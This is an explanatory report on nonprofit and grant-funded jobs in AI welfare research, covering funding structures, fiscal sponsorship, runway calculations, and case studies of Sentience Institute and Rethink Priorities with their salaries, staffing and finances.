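# Nonprofit and grant-funded research jobs in AI welfare

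## What the jobs are and how they are paid for

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited in morally relevant ways, and what to do about it. A small number of people do this work for a living. Some work at AI companies or universities, but many work at nonprofits with a handful of staff or live on personal grants, and their jobs depend on continued funding from donors.

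Robert Long, the philosopher who founded the nonprofit Eleos AI, divided the subject into four questions in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. They are what would make an AI system matter morally, how anyone could tell that a system has that property, what companies and governments should do, and where all this is heading. The work draws on philosophy, neuroscience, machine learning and law. Eleos, for example, carried out a welfare evaluation of the AI company Anthropic's model Claude before its release, and the research organization Rethink Priorities is building a model to estimate how likely a given AI system is to be conscious. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Many funders prefer the wider label "digital minds", which covers AI consciousness, sentience and moral status, and society's response to them.

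Estimates of the field's size are rough. In *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, 80,000 Hours estimated that "maybe only a few dozen people" were focused on the questions it considered most important as of early 2024. In May 2025, the grantmaker for digital minds at Longview Philanthropy, which chooses grants on behalf of donors, wrote that "only a few dozen people" worked on these questions full-time. The estimates use different definitions, so they don't show that the field stayed the same size.

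It has grown since. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that year, lists two new nonprofits, PRISM and CIMC. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, an issue of a newsletter on the field, adds Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds for early 2026. In mid-2026, *A Starting Guide to Digital Minds* described many more papers, students and research groups than a few years earlier, but gave no head count. "A few dozen" is best read as a 2025 figure and is probably too low for the end of 2026.

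Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for Proposals* still describes the shortage of people as the field's main bottleneck. Long said Eleos's bottleneck was "probably talent", then added that it needed money too. This seems at odds with *Digital minds governance*, a 2026 summary of interviews with 29 experts, which describes a field with "no talent pipeline, few organizations, few jobs". A lack of time for supervision may explain how people and jobs can both be scarce. Long spoke of talented people whose projects Eleos would love to supervise but has no time for. A newcomer can have the talent the field needs and still find nobody with the time or budget to take them on.

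### Forms of work

The most familiar arrangement is employment at a nonprofit. One small example is PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, which received its seed funding from Conscium, a company with an interest in machine consciousness, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter. In December 2025 PRISM opened applications for one full-time remote post, to be filled at either of two levels. The advert, *Lead Researcher / Research Director*, listed a salary of £60,000 to £90,000 for a lead researcher and £90,000 to £125,000 for a research director (about $78,000 to $163,000 across the two), with a pension contribution, equipment and a travel budget. PRISM wanted postgraduate training or its equivalent, published research in the area and a record of leading projects. The advert did not specify who would pay the salary or for how many years.

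Contractors work for a fixed period. In 2026 the New York University Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy sought two contractors for four months each to build tests of how much concern language models show for animals and for possibly sentient AI systems. Its *NYU CMEP call for EOIs* set $70 to $150 an hour for a technical lead working 20 to 30 hours a week, and $40 to $70 an hour for a researcher working 35 to 40. Over four months that comes to roughly $24,000 to $78,000 for the lead and $24,000 to $49,000 for the researcher. The hourly rates look generous compared with PRISM's salaries, but the contracts cover only four months of the year.

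A direct stipend is grant money that a funder pays to a researcher personally rather than through an employer. The researcher has a lot of freedom to choose what to work on, but has to handle taxes, health insurance and other matters that an employer would normally take care of. Fellowship programs also support individuals. For example, the Pivotal Research Fellowship funded Austin Smith's time on *Digital minds governance*.

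Other fellows are paid through a host institution. The funder makes a grant to a university, for example, which puts the researcher on its payroll. Longview supports a three-year pilot of this kind at the University of Toronto, which began in the fall of 2026. The university's *Artificial Consciousness Initiative* lists plans for a postdoctoral fellowship for an early-career researcher, workshops and a speaker series. A fellow hired this way has colleagues, a library and an academic title, but has to follow the host's rules and calendar. Longview's own research fellowships can be paid either way, and the stated amount is higher for direct payment because it has to cover insurance and travel.

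### What people do all day

Researchers' work ranges from writing conceptual papers to building software, and the NYU project is closer to the software work. The team writes questions and realistic scenarios, gives them to a language model, and has a second model grade the answers against criteria fixed in advance. It then adds welfare principles to the first model's standing instructions and checks whether the scores rise and whether the model becomes less capable or less safe. PRISM's researcher would spend more time with people, since the main task is to produce a State of AI Consciousness Report that brings together what experts in several disciplines know. Long finds it hard to hire people who are philosophical enough to ask which tests would make sense and technical enough to start building them.

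Operations staff keep the organization running and, in a field this young, also do much of the work of bringing people together. PRISM's *Field Building and Ops Coordinator*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, describes a mix of outreach, content and operations, with room to propose new projects. *Field Building & Ops Coordinator*, a job-board listing for the same post with an AI-generated description, also lists newsletters, podcasts, event logistics and compliance with charity rules, and classes the role as part-time. Eleos has looked for similar help through MATS, a mentorship program for AI safety researchers. In MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, it seeks "competent generalists" who could, among other things, run a workshop for legal experts on AI welfare.

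Managers hire, set priorities and raise money. Fundraising takes considerable time. An organization applying to Longview in 2026 had to submit a proposal of up to 1,500 words, a budget, the résumés of key staff and an account of what it would do if its application was rejected.

At organizations this small, jobs overlap. PRISM expected its researcher to help recruit staff, mentor junior researchers and advise on the makeup of an advisory board. Long said that Eleos's managing director, Rosie Campbell, also works on evaluations. Someone who wants only to do research may therefore be happier on a stipend or at a university than as the second hire at a new nonprofit, who may also have to do administrative work.

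### From donor to paycheck

Good Ventures, a large private foundation, relies on a philanthropic adviser, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025), to choose grants. The adviser's staff look for promising work, read the proposal and budget, and recommend a grant. If Good Ventures agrees, the money goes to a nonprofit, which spends it on salaries, payroll tax or software. The adviser's support is of little use to a researcher if the donor has ruled out the subject. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter's review of 2025, Good Ventures "appears now open" to digital minds work that Coefficient Giving recommends.

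Longview also acts as an intermediary between several donors and applicants. It ran its 2025 call with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. Applicants deal with Longview, but the donors keep some control. In 2026, for example, its career development fellows could ask for extra resources, which would be provided "at donors' discretion".

Some funding reaches nonprofits more directly. PRISM received seed money from Conscium, a company, and members of the public can donate through a nonprofit's website. A nonprofit can also earn income from commissioned research, which a client orders and pays for. The client sets the question and a deadline, whereas a grant usually supports work the researchers proposed.

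### Restricted and unrestricted grants

A nonprofit may spend a restricted grant only on a named project or team, but it may spend an unrestricted grant on anything within its charitable purpose. On its *AI Cognition Initiative* donation page, for example, Rethink Priorities collects money for the team that studies AI minds and directs donors who would rather make an "unrestricted gift" to a different page.

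The same adviser may give one recipient both general support and project grants. Epoch AI, a research group in the neighboring field of AI forecasting, lists its larger donations in *Our Funding*. They include $2.74 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a project that tracks data centers, and $22.7 million in October 2026 as general support. No AI welfare nonprofit is known to have received a grant anywhere near that size.

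A restricted grant to the AI welfare team protects its jobs when other teams run out of funding, because management can't lawfully move the money to those teams. But if the grant ends, the team's jobs are at risk even when the rest of the organization is doing well. Unrestricted money can save any job, but the director decides which. An employee can therefore tell little about the security of a particular job from a healthy bank balance without knowing how much of it is restricted, and to what.

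### Length and renewal

Most of this money covers short periods. Longview Philanthropy's digital minds research fellowships run for one or two years, and the second year is conditional. In another of its programs, on the danger of AI concentrating power in a few hands, Longview expected first grants to cover 6 to 18 months (*Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, 2026). Toronto's three years are long by comparison.

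Funders normally make a new decision about whether to renew a grant, and by then they may have new priorities or less to give. Someone with a 12-month grant who expects a decision to take three months has to reapply by the ninth month, often before the first results are out. An open-ended employment contract is less secure than it sounds, because an employer whose own grants last a year can't honestly promise more than that.

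### Fiscal sponsorship

A new project is often not yet a legal entity when a funder first wants to support it. In the United States, setting up a tax-exempt charity takes time and paperwork, so many projects begin under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money and handles payroll and compliance for them. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), the sponsor may also do the bookkeeping and tax filings, and must make sure the project spends the funds properly.

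The type of fiscal sponsorship agreement strongly affects how researchers are employed and how much independence they have. *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes two common types. In Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which has complete authority over the work and the spending. The project's leader becomes the sponsor's employee or volunteer, and a researcher employed this way receives a salary from the sponsor and is supervised by it. In Model C, the project stays separate and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants. The sponsor controls the funds until it grants them and requires reports on how the project used them. Researchers keep more independence under Model C, but the project has to arrange its own payroll or do without one.

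Rethink Priorities itself sponsors projects through its *Special Projects* program, which also offers finance administration, recruitment and operational support. In 2024 it sponsored or incubated seven projects, which it expected to spend a total of $6.45 million that year. It charges a fee for sponsorship. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide to such arrangements, warns that sponsorship may also slow decisions and that the sponsor's rules may limit how a project hires, travels and manages its money. Some funders also help with operations. Longview Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, for example, mentioned possible free operational support for new organizations.

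### Two measures of security

Two simple calculations make it easier to compare jobs whose money comes in such different forms. Runway is the number of months that an organization or a person can keep going on money already in hand. After the loss of a funder it is

$$\text{runway} = \frac{\text{reserves}}{\text{monthly spending} - \text{remaining monthly income}}$$

Take an invented nonprofit with $400,000 in reserves. It spends $80,000 a month, and after one funder leaves it still receives $20,000 a month from others. Its reserves shrink by $60,000 a month, so they last 6.7 months. (If the remaining income covers the spending, the reserves don't shrink at all and the formula doesn't apply.)

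The runway depends on what counts as reserves. If $150,000 of the invented nonprofit's money is restricted to a future conference, only $250,000 is left for salaries, and the runway drops to 4.2 months. Management can lengthen it by spending less. At $50,000 a month, the full $400,000 would last 8 months. But most of a small research group's spending is pay, so a longer runway for the organization may mean that some of its staff leave in the first month. The formula also works for a stipend holder, with savings in place of reserves and rent and groceries in place of payroll.

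Funder concentration is how far income depends on one or a few donors. The quickest version is the largest funder's share. A fuller one squares each funder's share and adds up the results, a sum that economists know as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. For an invented organization that gets 60% of its income from one funder, 30% from another and 10% from a third, it is

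$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

The score is 1 with a single funder and 0.1 with ten equal funders. A score of 0.46 is about what two equal funders would produce, so the third funder adds very little safety.

If the 60% funder and the 30% funder in the invented case both follow the same philanthropic adviser, a change in that adviser's views could remove 90% of the income. Counting those two funders as one gives a score of 0.82.

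## Sentience Institute: work at a very small research group

Sentience Institute is a remote, US-registered nonprofit that studies which beings people think deserve moral concern, and why. It has never had more than a handful of staff. It began studying AI earlier than most groups in the field. Its public accounts go back far enough to show how a very small employer gets through good and bad years.

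### From farmed animals to digital minds

Sentience Institute began in June 2017 with two staff, Kelly Witwicki as executive director and Jacy Reese as research director. Both later took the surname Anthis. They came from Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation that was separating its political campaigns from its research. According to its *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, the foundation gave the new institute $60,000. That money had to last until December, and the founders planned to interview a third person once they had raised another $23,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as fiscal sponsor while the institute applied for tax-exempt status.

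The founders called their subject "moral circle expansion", or widening the set of beings whose interests people take into account. They started with farmed animals, where advocates wanted research on strategy and large donors were already active. In late 2020 the institute added artificial sentience as a second focus. Sentience Institute (2021) argued that artificial sentience could become much more common than biological sentience in the far future, and that few if any other organizations gave it priority. By 2022 digital minds had become the institute's main focus. It has kept some animal work, including a survey of attitudes to animal farming that was still running in 2025.

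Staff could apply their methods from animal advocacy research to the study of artificial entities. Jamie Harris, who hosted the institute's podcast on animal advocacy, was first author of its 2021 literature review on the moral consideration of artificial entities.

### Staff numbers

The institute doesn't publish a yearly head count, so these partial figures come from its reports and filings. Sentience Institute (2018) reported growing from three people to four that summer. There is no figure for 2019. In 2020 it hired one person and had no administrative staff. In 2022 it hired two researchers and a generalist, and by 2023 it had staff in the US, the UK, Greece and Australia, which implies at least four people.

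The tax data seem to contradict this. Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists one employee for 2022, the year of the three hires. The most likely explanation is that the filing counts only people on the US payroll.

The institute's spending is the best evidence of how many staff it had in 2024. It spent $81,805 on salaries and benefits and $53,696 on activities outside the US. Even if all the foreign spending was pay, the total would cover only about two full-time researchers at $60,000 each, which was the institute's 2021 estimate of the cost. The institute's team page lists four research staff besides the founders, but it is an unreliable guide to current staffing because one biography describes a book due in September 2023 as forthcoming. No count exists for 2025 or 2026, but at least one research fellow, Janet Pauketat, was still there in January 2026.

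### The researcher job

Sentience Institute (2023) advertised for a full-time researcher and accepted applications on a rolling basis. The job was remote, with flexible hours of around 40 a week and 28 days of paid leave. The institute couldn't sponsor US visas but was open to arrangements for people living abroad. It offered $50,000 to $65,000, or the equivalent adjusted for local living costs, depending on qualifications and need. Two years later, PRISM's pay for a lead researcher started at roughly $78,000, above the top of that range.

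The researcher would help the team choose projects, carry them out fairly independently and review colleagues' drafts. They could also take on administration, management and media interviews, depending on preference and ability. Most of the institute's research at the time consisted of psychological experiments and surveys, and it hoped to add people from sociology, economics or the study of how humans interact with computers and robots. Applicants needed research experience and expertise in at least one method the institute used. It preferred a PhD but didn't require one.

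Applicants filled in a form with a short statement of research interests, then had an interview of about an hour and a trial task of at most two hours, such as analyzing raw survey data. The advert didn't state whether the trial task was paid.

Getting the job was much harder. *2020 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2020) counted 123 applications for one post, including at least seven from candidates the institute would have been very happy to hire. In 2022, according to Sentience Institute (2022), 98 people applied for the research posts and two got them, while 108 applied for the generalist post. The institute would have been "thrilled to hire" at least five more people from each pool. In those years it turned away good candidates for lack of money, although Longview Philanthropy and Robert Long describe a field short of talent.

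In January 2026, Sentience Institute's *Get Involved* invited expressions of interest from researchers but said that no hiring round was under way. No later opening is known.

### Income, spending and reserves

The figures below come from Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*, a copy of the institute's returns up to 2024 on Form 990, which US charities file each year with the tax authority. The last column shows how long the institute's money would last if all income stopped and spending stayed at that year's level.

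| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves at year's end | Runway with no income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 | 2.3 months |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 | 9.6 months |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 | 25.1 months |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 | 33.5 months |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 | 21.7 months |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 | 15.9 months |
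| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 | 27.7 months |

The institute was least financially secure at the end of 2018. It had tried to raise $120,000 so that it could start 2019 with nine months of funding, but it finished the year with enough for a little over two. Its finances recovered in 2019.

Lower spending contributed a lot to later improvements in the runway. Between 2019 and 2020, spending fell by half and the runway grew from under 10 months to 25, even though income also dropped sharply. Something similar happened in 2024, when spending fell by 38%.

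The result for 2024 also depends on future income. If donations and investment income stayed at that year's level, the institute would lose about $9,200 a month and its reserves would last 41 months, until mid-2028. With no income, they would last until about April 2027. If spending had returned to its 2023 level while income stayed at the 2024 level, they would have run out around October 2026.

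Much of the institute's reserves came from investments. In 2024 it spent $110,727 more than it took in, but its reserves grew because its investments gained $140,164. Without that gain, the reserves would have lasted 17.4 months instead of 27.7. In 2022 income exceeded spending by $39,138, but reserves fell by almost $29,000, which implies a loss of about $68,000, presumably on investments. Intellispect's *Sentience Institute Inc*, which reproduces the 2021 return, shows that publicly traded securities made up $272,286 of that year's reserves, or 80%. Donors placed no restrictions on the reserves, so the institute could spend all of them on salaries.

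Pay at the institute has been modest. The highest-paid officer received $52,596 in 2020. US wages totaled $52,942 in 2022, according to Give Freely's *Sentience Institute Inc*. That was probably one person's salary, since the institute had one US employee. The directors, including both founders, received nothing in 2024.

### Who pays

The public record names some donors but doesn't show how much the institute depends on any of them. The *Sentience Institute* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says the institute had received $80,000 from Effective Altruism Funds and $50,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as of July 2022. The $50,000 appears to be the general support grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists under the name of the investor Jaan Tallinn. Cause IQ also lists $50,000 from Founders Pledge, $25,000 from the Mercatus Center,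 $60,100 from Fidelity's charitable fund and $50,000 from Vanguard's. Intellispect lists another $20,000 from Schwab's charitable fund.

Fidelity, Vanguard and Schwab run donor-advised funds, accounts where people set aside money for charity and later recommend who should get it. The donor behind such a grant usually stays anonymous. The public copy of Sentience Institute's tax return also omits contributors' names, and the institute's *Transparency* page has its bylaws and tax returns but no list of donors.

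The 2024 return contains one clue about how concentrated the institute's funding is. To show that it has broad public support, a charity calculates how much of its support over five years came from large private donors, counting only what each gave above 2% of the total. For the institute, that excess was $160,460 out of $714,420, or 22%. The true concentration could be a good deal higher because the test exempts grants from other public charities, including the big donor-advised funds. Nobody outside the institute can calculate the concentration index from these figures.

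The returns show how suddenly giving can change. Contributions fell 75%, from $188,945 in 2023 to $46,641 in 2024. The co-founder wrote in *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) that the focus on research had left "limited time for fundraising", which may explain part of the drop. The field had also lost a major source of money in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and, by the institute's account, left many similar organizations "scrambling for funding".

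### The AIMS survey

The institute is best known for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which measures the views of a nationally representative sample of US adults on AI and its moral standing. The institute first ran the survey in 2021 and repeated it in 2023, with a supplement of 111 questions, and again in November and December 2024. It ran a fourth wave and another supplement in 2025.

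In the first wave, 74.9% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48.3% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. Respondents could agree without believing that sentient AIs exist. The institute had asked its own researchers and users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the results. On questions about moral concern, the forecasts were too low for 18 items and too high for 6. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that moral concern rose significantly between 2021 and 2023.

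A survey like this gives a junior researcher a steady source of papers because the team has already built the questionnaire, each wave brings new data, and several people can write about different parts of it. In 2025, the institute published peer-reviewed papers from AIMS on trust and regulation, how people imagine a future with sentient AI, and the results of the first two waves. It also releases data openly, so other academics can use and cite the work.

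Working in a small group may also make it easier to become a first author, which in psychology usually means having done most of the work. The publication list sent with the co-founder's job notice, *Postdoc in digital minds and moral circle expansion* (Anthis, 2023), puts Pauketat first on the 2021 AIMS report and Ali Ladak first on two experiments. Ladak's staff biography mentions postgraduate degrees in economics and cognitive science but no doctorate. At a large university lab, someone at that stage might well be a middle author. A PhD program or later employer can check a first-author paper, but not an internal memo.

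Papers can take years to publish. One experiment, on how 11 features of an artificial being affect people's moral concern for it, was already in progress in November 2021, but the paper didn't come out until May 2024, at a leading conference on human-computer interaction. A researcher with one year of funding could do all the work on a study like that and still have nothing in print when looking for the next job. Publishing a report and the data before the paper, as the institute did with AIMS in 2022, helps.

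### Freedom and its costs

The institute gave junior researchers more choice than most research jobs do. Its researchers could pick their methods, take a statistics course during work hours and negotiate their job title. The institute was also willing to choose a publication format partly to help an early-career author's prospects.

In return, the institute asked for people who could work with "limited structure or supervision". New staff could expect frequent meetings at first, and colleagues reviewed work before publication, but with so few people there might be nobody who knew a given method well. The founders saw this problem early, writing in 2017 that their top concern about communicating the research was the staff's lack of PhDs and academic appointments. Pauketat, who has a doctorate in psychology and held a postdoctoral post at Princeton, has since filled some of that gap, and the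 institute has worked with a robotics lab at the University of Chicago. Someone who arrives with a doctorate and a research plan probably loses little, but a recent graduate would be wise to find a mentor elsewhere before accepting.

Researchers also have almost no room for promotion. The research titles are researcher and research fellow, and a team of two to four hardly needs a manager between it and the founders. The only recent opening with a route to the top was for a generalist. In its 2022 advert, *Generalist*, Sentience Institute offered $45,000 to $60,000, with more for seniority, and would consider an experienced candidate for executive director. But that job involved grant applications, recruitment and the newsletter, with only some research. A researcher who wants to lead a team will most likely have to leave, as J. Mohorčich did for an assistant professorship.

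The institute's reliance on its founders is the hardest risk to measure. Witwicki ran the organization and built up its funding for the first three years, then stepped back. By 2024 Jacy Anthis, a PhD fellow at the University of Chicago according to the institute's staff biography, chaired the board, kept the books and signed the tax return, all without pay. The founders held two of the four board seats. Unpaid leadership leaves more money for researchers' salaries, but the institute's survival then depends on people who earn their living elsewhere. Replacing Anthis with a paid director at even $60,000 a year would have raised 2024 spending by more than a third.

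## Rethink Priorities: an AI welfare team inside a larger research organization

Rethink Priorities is a remote nonprofit that researches how donors, charities and policymakers can do the most good with limited money. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in 2018, and it had more than 60 staff when Davis became sole chief executive. Its departments work on animal welfare, global health, public opinion and AI. The main departments expected to spend $5.75 million in 2025, about 35 times what Sentience Institute spent in 2024. AI welfare is a small part of its work, done by about half a dozen researchers who also work on other subjects.

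### From invertebrates to AI

The AI welfare researchers belong to the Worldview Investigations team, which studies philosophical questions that affect how donors divide their money between causes. Rethink Priorities launched the team in January 2023 under Bob Fischer. Its methods grew out of earlier work on animals. To judge whether invertebrates are sentient, researchers listed observable traits that could indicate sentience and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each. Researchers on the Moral Weight Project then estimated how much welfare different species are capable of, and worked out how to use the estimates when comparing the cost-effectiveness of charities.

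The team's Digital Consciousness Model takes a similar approach to AI. Since scientists disagree about what consciousness is, the model covers a wide range of theories instead of relying on one. The researchers check an AI system for features that count for or against consciousness under those theories. The model is Bayesian, meaning it starts from an initial probability and adjusts it as evidence comes in. In its project description, Rethink Priorities also planned to use a Monte Carlo method, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from a plausible range. The model estimates how likely a given system is to be conscious, and the team can update the estimate as AI changes. The estimate depends on the starting probability and how much weight each theory gets, so it can't settle the disagreement between the theories. New York University's Center for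 Mind, Ethics, and Policy held a workshop on the model in 2025, and Rethink Priorities posted a detailed introduction to it in January 2026.

The same researchers run the AI Cognition Initiative. In October 2025 its website was titled Rethink Priorities' *Synthetic Cognitive Systems Initiative* and listed five senior researchers. The present name appeared a month later in a fundraising post by Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*. For 2026 they planned to extend the consciousness model, present it to AI companies and do more technical research on digital minds. They also planned a large project on the risk attitudes of AI systems, meaning how willing a system is to gamble when making decisions for someone.

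By the spring of 2026 the initiative had its own website and donation page, and its research covered risk attitudes, consciousness and what the team calls cognitive mechanisms, including whether AI systems can examine their own states, have real preferences or keep a stable personality. Fellows from the Future Impact Group, a part-time research program, do some of that work under the team's supervision. The initiative then advertised for two more researchers, with a deadline of June 12. The adverts still placed it within Worldview Investigations, so it was a research program with its own public name and fund, but not a separate department. No later change to that status is known, and Rethink Priorities hasn't announced whether it filled the two posts.

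### How long the money lasts

Davis and colleagues published a table of how much money each department held at the end of September 2025 and how much it expected to spend that year. The last column below shows how long each department could have continued at that rate without new funding.

| Area | Held at September 30, 2025 | Estimated 2025 spending | Runway with no income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
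| Global health and development | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | 14.7 months |
| Animal welfare | $1,405,000 | $1,595,000 | 10.6 months |
| Worldview Investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | 6.5 months |
| Surveys and data analysis | $220,000 | $355,000 | 7.4 months |
| AI strategy (new) | $15,000 | $25,000 | 7.2 months |
| Core operations | $1,590,000 | $1,915,000 | 10.0 months |
| Total | $4,940,000 | $5,750,000 | 10.3 months |

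Worldview Investigations had the shortest runway of any area at Rethink Priorities. Without new income, its money would have run out in mid-April 2026. The team had little more than six months of funding, while Rethink Priorities aims for at least 12 months in every area, partly because its funders tend to decide on grants once a year.

The table's figure of 10.3 months for the whole organization compares funds and spending for the same teams, although it uses the lower 2025 spending. The same $4.94 million would cover 7.9 months of the 2026 core budget of $7.5 million, which assumed no growth, but that budget doesn't cover the same teams as the table. According to the post's footnotes, the table leaves out the fundraising team, the Special Projects team and a new team that works across departments. The $7.5 million also leaves out Special Projects, because it pays for itself, but probably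 includes the other two teams. That may be part of the reason the budget is $1.75 million higher than the table's total for 2025.

The sums in the table are also restricted funds, according to the footnotes. Rethink Priorities tries to hold about three months' worth of unrestricted money as well. If it had met that target and shared the money evenly, Worldview Investigations would have had about nine and a half months of funding instead of six and a half. But the three months was a target, not a reported balance, and management doesn't have to share the money evenly.

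Rethink Priorities' latest audited accounts, *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), show that it held $18.4 million in cash at the end of 2024. That figure overstates what the organization could spend freely, because donors had restricted $6.6 million of its funds to outside projects it sponsors, such as the AI safety group Apollo Research, and another $3.8 million to its own programs. Only $404,800, equal to about 2% of the cash, was set aside for Worldview Investigations. The organization also had $4.7 million in unrestricted funds, up from less than $1 million a year earlier. That would cover about seven and a half months of the 2026 core budget, but there is no comparable figure for late 2025.

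The team's restricted money grew slightly, from $404,800 at the end of 2024 to $445,000 nine months later, while the team was probably spending about $69,000 a month. If spending was even and both balances were counted the same way, the team must have received roughly $660,000 in new grants, donations or help from the organization's general funds. The balance covered only about six months of spending at each date, but the team was bringing in money about as fast as it spent it.

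### How a restricted grant shapes a job

Worldview Investigations wanted up to $2 million more by the end of 2026. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025), a shorter summary with the same title as the fundraising post, describes the money as funding for work that existing grants couldn't cover. The largest example was $825,000 for cross-cause prioritization, which compares the value of spending on AI, animals and global health. The team's total spending for 2025 was also $825,000. The team requested $130,000 for research on the policy and social implications of digital consciousness, including whether society should give digital minds individual rights, as it does people, or welfare protections like those for animals.

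The smaller sum pays for about one researcher for a year. In 2024, payroll taxes and benefits added 22% to Rethink Priorities' salary costs, so a researcher earning about $100,000, the middle of the current pay range, costs about $123,000 a year. Core operations cost about 50 cents for every dollar the other departments in the table spend. If the grant also had to cover its share of core operations, it would pay for the same researcher for roughly eight months.

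Davis and colleagues told donors that their gifts "can directly influence the extent to which we focus on each" of the team's subjects, including digital welfare. This is a reasonable offer to donors, but it means that the balance of an employee's work can change with the next large gift. If a donor paid for the cross-cause project and nobody paid for the one on digital consciousness, a philosopher on the team might keep their job but would spend the year comparing causes.

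According to Rethink Priorities, OpenAI gave a grant for three papers on how the preferences of AI systems should relate to those of their users. The papers deal with how much risk an AI agent should take on a person's behalf and what limits would protect everyone else. This work is closer to AI safety than to AI welfare, although experiments on a model's preferences can be useful to both. The size of the grant isn't public. Some readers may be uneasy that a team that estimates whether AI systems are conscious has taken money from a company that sells them. The conflict of interest is smaller because the grant was for different work, but it would remain if the team came to depend on such money.

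The new posts vary in how close they are to AI welfare. *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* is an AI welfare research post in the ordinary sense. The researcher would run experiments on the personas, preferences and introspection of language models. Applicants must be able to set up open-source models on rented computers and study what happens inside them, for example by altering part of a model's internal activity and watching how the output changes. Rethink Priorities wants someone who cares about what a result would mean as well as what the model does.

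The other new hire, the *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)*, would first study the market for AI companions, including who uses them, how large the market may become and whether a few global companies will dominate it. The results could matter for AI welfare, since market pressure affects how human-like a company makes its products. But an economist who wanted to study the interests of AI systems directly would have to wait, because projects on the current market take up most of the first year.

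Unrestricted money gives researchers more room to start something new. Rethink Priorities used it to begin its early work on digital consciousness and the Moral Weight Project. But donors restricted 92% of what they gave the organization in 2024, and its main institutional funders usually give no unrestricted support. The team also lost money it had expected for work on digital sentience that year, when Good Ventures withdrew from the subject.

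In its 2024 accounts, Rethink Priorities also warns that it might have to return restricted money if it doesn't meet the donor's terms. It returned $400,000 to contributors in 2024 and $1.7 million in 2023. It doesn't explain why in the accounts, so the reason may not have been a failure to meet donors' terms.

### Pay and contracts

Both AI Cognition Initiative posts offered $75,900 to $125,400 a year for full-time work, depending on experience and seniority. The bottom of that range is well above $65,000, the most Sentience Institute offered in 2023, and close to the starting pay for PRISM's lead researcher. Rethink Priorities sets salaries with a formula and doesn't negotiate, so candidates can't use a better offer elsewhere to get higher pay, and those reluctant to negotiate don't end up with less than colleagues at the same level.

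AI welfare isn't the best-paid work at Rethink Priorities. In July 2026 the animal welfare department advertised a job studying how AI will affect animals, with a salary of $80,000 to $135,000 (Rethink Priorities, *Researcher AI x Animals*). The gap with AI policy is much wider, so someone who could do either gives up a lot of money by choosing AI welfare. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Rethink Priorities set up, was still part of the organization in 2025, when it advertised salaries of up to $220,000 (IAPS, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*).

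Rethink Priorities offers the benefits of an established employer. Staff get flexible hours, unlimited vacation that includes three weeks of organization-wide breaks, and four to nine months of parental leave, some of it unpaid. They can spend 10% of their work time on professional development. US employees also get a retirement contribution of up to 3% of salary. The organization can sometimes sponsor a visa for the US or UK, which Sentience Institute couldn't do. The job centers on experiments on language models, and the $40 monthly budget for AI tools would cover few of them, so project funds presumably pay for the computing.

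Applicants for the AI and animals post go through a written screening of about an hour, a skills test, an interview and reference checks. The test takes three to five hours and pays $45 an hour. The organization may use a similar process for AI welfare researchers, but its adverts for those jobs don't describe one.

The adverts for the AI Cognition Initiative don't mention an end date or a grant that pays for the post. They list the employment type as "flexible", which probably refers to hours, since the salary is lower for part-time work. Elsewhere in the organization, *Senior Researcher in the Animal Welfare Department*, an advert from early 2025, described a continuing or permanent job, and IAPS offered permanent contracts. Even a permanent job depends on renewed grants, so applicants have good reason to ask which grant covers the salary, when it runs out and what work they would do if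 it weren't renewed.

### How far a larger employer protects its staff

The clearest advantage is that colleagues do the researchers' administrative work. Rethink Priorities' staff list from November 2025 shows three people in finance, three in hiring and personnel, three fundraisers and two in communications. One of the fundraisers, Janique Behman, looks after Worldview Investigations and the survey team. At Sentience Institute, by comparison, the unpaid board chair kept the books. A larger organization can also cope better when someone is away. In 2024, Rethink Priorities hired a consulting business run by its former chief operating officer, partly to help the animal welfare department while a staff member was on parental leave.

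This support is expensive. Core operations made up a third of the 2025 spending in the table, although that figure includes some help for sponsored projects. Few foundations like to pay for administrative staff such as accountants, so an organization of this size has to keep raising unrestricted money or charge part of its operating costs to each grant.

Commissioned research brings in money that doesn't depend on a donor's interest in AI welfare. In 2024 clients paid the organization $1.9 million, or 9% of its income, mostly for research. Worldview Investigations has also taken on commissioned work, including a series of short studies for a large funder on how to divide money between different moral outlooks. But most contracts start and finish within a year. At the end of 2024, signed contracts covered only about $620,000 of future fees, a third of what clients paid that year.

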